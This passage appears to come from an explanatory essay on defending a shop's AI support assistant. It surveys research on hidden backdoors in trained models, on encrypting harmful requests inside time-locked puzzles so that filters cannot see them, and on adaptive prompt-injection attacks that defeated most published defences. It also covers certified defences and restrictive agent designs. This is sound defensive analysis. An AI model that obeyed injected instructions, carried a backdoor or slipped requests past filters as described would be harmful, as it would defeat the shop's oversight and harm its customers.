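An engineer who inspected the model's parameters might still notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in two simple kinds of model, networks with a single hidden layer and models that use a method called random Fourier features, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The firm runs the normal training program on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, as much of cryptography does.

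The result also limits how well a buyer can check that a classifier resists evasion. Even if somebody invented a training method that left no adversarial examples, a dishonest firm could deliver a classifier that looked the same but had an adversarial example for every input.

The attacker in these proofs is the trainer, who has much more control than someone who slips documents into the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning the data would probably leave traces that existing methods can detect. The stronger proof also doesn't extend to large language models.

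A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for some tasks, using ideas related to random self-reducibility. A simple case is a task whose true answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs. For any r:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

A user who wants the answer for x can pick r at random, ask the model about x + r and about r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each question looks random by itself, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model. The method works only when the true answers have a known structure that lets the user recover the answer for x from answers to random questions, and nobody knows of such a structure for deciding whether an email is abusive.

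### Requests that a filter has no time to read

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters placed around a model that its operator doesn't trust. Its main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. In the best-known version, the solver must square a number many times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know the primes.

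The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it or distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. A slower filter might, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model would still use the untrusted model.

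The theorem is that such a model exists for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. Ball and colleagues built their model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived flaws have caused real losses before. They cite a 2016 attack in which someone stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed an unlikely special case.

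They prove a similar result for filters that check outputs, even filters that run for longer than the model. This result assumes that harm is hard to recognise in the output. If harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. For example, the shop can check a reply for another customer's card number with a few lines of code. It would be much harder to detect that a business plan saves money by quietly excluding certain clients.

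All three lines of work show that an attack or a dangerous model must exist under the stated conditions. None of them shows how likely a real attacker is to find the attack, or covers ordinary code that restricts what a model's output can trigger. Only testing can show how well a particular defence works.

### Twelve defences against attackers who knew them

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks. In most of these attacks, a program wrote a text, observed the defended system's response, and used that response to improve the text.

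| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting, which marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt wording | Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt wording | RPO, a prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
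| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

For most of the 12 defenses, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

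Attacks on the defence MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls again. The search program beat MELON in 76% of cases without a description of the defence. With a description, it found texts that affected the model differently during the second run, and the rate rose to 95%.

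More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a smaller set of scenarios that allowed a comparison, the search program succeeded in 69% and the contestants in 100%. A scenario counted as beaten if any one contestant succeeded, so these figures don't show that a typical contestant was better than the program.

The percentages in the table count scenarios in which the attacker eventually found a text that worked, given generous computing power and, for the detectors, access to their scores. They don't measure the share of attacks that would succeed against a shop. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which make up most known real-world attacks. They also point out that testing can never prove a defence robust, and can at best show that strong attempts to break it failed.

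### Defences tested in 2026

Later results are mostly similar. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against fixed attacks but let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. That figure comes from only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A leaked secret is presumably easy to recognise with code written to look for it, but the same check would not detect that a model had granted an undeserved refund.

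A failed attack can also mean that the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training models to resist injection, reports tests of an existing program for adaptive attacks on several defended models. In most cases the program never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and describes the question as open.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger attacker. A group of AI agents shared notes while searching for an injection that worked, making up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Each injection was meant to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a chemistry lesson. Kurakin and colleagues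 chose harmless actions to measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous action. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted the attack.

| Model | Held out for 150 attempts | Held out for all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
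| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Google's customers should expect better results than these, because the researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models. In a separate test, they left those defences on and used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a standard set in which the attacker's goals are malicious. The agents got through Gemini 3.6 Flash's defences in six of the 80. However, the agents had only 25 attempts at each scenario and ran on a weaker model, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results came from the defences.

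Attacks succeeded more often when the attacking agents ran on a stronger model. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario when the agents ran on one of the Flash models, but attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios when the agents ran on Argon itself. A product's measured resistance could therefore fall after release, without any change to the product, as attackers get access to better models.

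Attacks collected from a public contest for human testers now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. That result alone does not show that the problem is nearly solved. Kurakin and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's models, so their results neither support nor undermine the low rates that Anthropic has published for Opus 5.

### Guarantees that hold up to a limit

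Adaptive tests can miss an attack, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can work. Randomised smoothing is one such defence against evasion. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original has little effect on the noisy copies as a group, so it can't change the result by much.

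If the noise has standard deviation s and the winning class gets a share p of the answers, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

R = s × z(p)

As in the discussion of prompt wording, z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With s = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. R measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so this R allows every value to change by about 0.006. More noise can give a larger R, but it also makes the picture harder to classify. The program can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

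Smoothing can also disable some backdoors, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a dishonest trainer who knows how much noise the user will add can design a backdoor that survives it.

A different method, partition voting, limits the damage from poisoning. Suppose the shop has 100,000 labelled emails and wants to sort new ones into complaints, abuse and spam. It divides the labelled emails into 250 parts of 400 and trains a separate model on each. For one new email, 150 models vote "complaint", 60 vote "abuse" and 40 vote "spam".

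Each training email is in only one part, so altering it can change only one model's vote. An attacker does best by switching votes from "complaint" to "abuse", and each switch narrows the gap of 90 by two. After 44 altered emails, "complaint" still wins by 106 to 104, but the 45th could produce a tie. Altering 44 emails therefore can't change the result, whichever emails the attacker chooses and whether he changes the text or the label. If the shop uses an email's text to decide which part it belongs to, an edit could move the email to another part and affect two models, so the guarantee would cover only 22 edits.

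The guarantee is specific to each new email. If the vote had been 130 to 110, the guarantee would cover only nine altered examples. Some of the attacks on labelling would also exceed the limit, since the dictionary attack on SpamBayes used 101 emails and Kegelmeyer's experiment flipped 100 labels. This defence might still stop them, but the shop would have no proof that it would.

Voting reduces accuracy because each model trains on 400 emails instead of 100,000. If 400 are enough to learn the task, the loss is small. But a phrase that occurs in only 100 of the 100,000 emails can reach at most 100 of the 250 models, so most of them never learn what it means. Voting also can't distinguish poisoned emails from honest ones, so changing 44 training emails to genuine examples of a new kind of abuse wouldn't change the verdict on the email above either.

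Language models trained this way would lose much of their ability to learn from rare examples. The shop would also have to run 250 models for every email, which may be practical with a small filter but hardly with a large language model.

### Designing the assistant to limit the damage

The shop can also assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an application on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. All six make the assistant less flexible.

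In the simplest design, the action selector, the shop's assistant reads the email and picks an action from a fixed list, such as sending a link to the customer's last order or opening a return. It never receives the result of the action. A hidden instruction can at worst make it pick the wrong action, and the shop has made sure that every action on the list is safe. But the assistant can't help a customer who needs something that isn't on the list.

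Another approach, plan-then-execute, has the assistant commit to a series of steps before it reads anything from third parties. For the customer with the leaking kettle, it might plan to look up her order, read the product page and write a reply. A hostile review on that page can't add a refund to the plan, though it can still put false claims into the reply. The assistant also can't change its plan if the product page shows that the manufacturer has recalled the kettle. Planning ahead doesn't protect against instructions in the customer's own email, because the assistant bases the plan on that email.

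To count the reviews that mention leaks, the shop could use a pattern called map-reduce. A separate copy of the model reads each review and may answer only yes or no, and ordinary code counts the answers. One hostile review then changes the count by one, just as one poisoned part changes one vote in partition voting. The shop learns how many kettles leaked, but nothing else from the reviews.

In the dual-model pattern, a reading model with no tools handles untrusted text, and an acting model uses tools without seeing that text. If a customer gives a new delivery address, the reading model stores it under a name such as ADDRESS. The acting model can request a delivery to ADDRESS without seeing what it contains, and ordinary software fills in the contents. The reading model can still be misled, so the address could be wrong.

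With context minimisation, the software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a database query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for the price of a car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. When the model writes its answer, it has the price but not the instruction. It may also lack details from the message that would have improved the answer.

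The paper's case study of a furniture retailer's support chatbot assumes that the chatbot doesn't retrieve product reviews. The imaginary shop's assistant does retrieve them, and stopping it from doing so may be the easiest improvement available.

### CaMeL and programs written in advance

The sixth pattern has a model write a short program before anyone reads the untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a worked-out version of it. At the shop, the model might write this from the standing rules on refunds:

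```
order = find_order(customer_account)
fault = read(email, "damaged, late, unwanted or other")
if refund_allowed(order, fault):
    refund(order.card, order.price)
```

The first line finds the order through the customer's logged-in account. In the second, a model without tools reads the email and returns one of four words. The third applies the shop's rules in ordinary code, and the fourth refunds the original card.

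A hidden instruction to pay $400 to a different account would have no effect, because the amount and the card come from the order record. An injection can at most change "unwanted" to "damaged", which a customer could also do by lying. The separation protects the program's structure, but the shop still has to decide whether to believe the customer.

CaMeL also tags every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, an interpreter checks the tags against the rules. If a longer program had copied a bank account number from the email, the interpreter could block a refund to that account.

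*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects the published results for CaMeL and similar systems. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. It was designed to stop a particular kind of injection, and none of that kind succeeded.

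CaMeL's developers also demonstrated ways for information to leak indirectly. Suppose a program contacts the courier once for every item in an order. The courier can count the requests to learn how many items the customer bought, even though no message contained that number. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent an injection from making a summary or reply misleading.

The hardest tasks are those where a stranger's text has to determine what the system does, such as adding a meeting to a calendar if an email asks for one. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for such systems. Almost all of a support desk's work is of this kind, so the shop would have to foresee most kinds of request and write rules for them.

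They also object that researchers have tested most of these systems only on fixed attacks, as they had the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. To help fill this gap, they attacked Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. In this test, the agent ran on a small open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
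|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, but its attempt to make the harmful action look routine may also have made the agent less likely to carry it out. In this study, the agent completed far fewer tasks with Progent and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own tools on the same principle, and they describe the results as preliminary.

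### Permissions that depend on what the model has read

David C advises limiting a model's tools with ordinary code but leaves open how strict the limits should be. Narisetty and colleagues offer one answer by applying K. J. Biba's 1977 security model to AI agents. Under Biba's rules, a program that reads untrusted data drops to the trust level of that data, and from then on it can't authorise anything that requires a higher level. An AI model's permissions therefore fall to those of whoever wrote the text it has just read.

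Suppose the assistant has permission to refund up to $100. Once it opens a customer's email, it loses that permission and can do only what the customer could do herself. She can request a refund but can't approve one, so the assistant can only pass on her request, and the shop's ordinary code or a member of staff decides whether to approve it. Anyone who hides an instruction in the email gains nothing, because they could have made the same request through the website.

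Biba's rule concerns unauthorised changes. To prevent leaks as well, the shop would have to limit what the assistant can look up and send. If the assistant then read a stranger's product review, it would lose access to the customer's order, which the stranger has no right to see, and could no longer answer a question that involved both. The shop could get around this by having a separate copy of the model read the review and return only a yes or no.

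The rule also depends on correct records of who wrote what. If a manager pastes a stranger's paragraph into the system prompt, the software will treat it as the manager's own, and the assistant will keep permissions it should have lost. Checks on who edits prompts, who labels examples and who supplies tuning data are therefore still necessary.

### Approval by a person

A restricted assistant can regain permission for a single action if a person approves it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend confirmation for sensitive actions, but warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe ones. Even an attentive reviewer can miss an attack that hides data in characters the screen doesn't display.

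Suppose the assistant proposes 300 refunds a day and an employee spends 30 seconds reviewing each. That takes two and a half hours, a large part of the work the assistant was meant to save. If one proposal in 1,000 results from an injection, she sees one every three or four days, after approving about a thousand legitimate ones. She has little reason to expect the next proposal to be different, and the attacker will have tried to make it look like the others.

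The person approving the assistant's actions would do better with fewer decisions to make and better information. The approval screen should show the order record and the amount, taken directly from the database. If it showed only the assistant's summary, a prompt injection that misled the assistant could mislead her too.

The shop could also ask her to approve only refunds above $100, which might leave 20 a day. An attacker would then ask for $99 several times, so the refund code would also need to limit each account's total. A shop-wide limit of perhaps $3,000 a day would cap the loss even if she approved everything, but an attacker could use up the day's allowance and delay refunds for honest customers.
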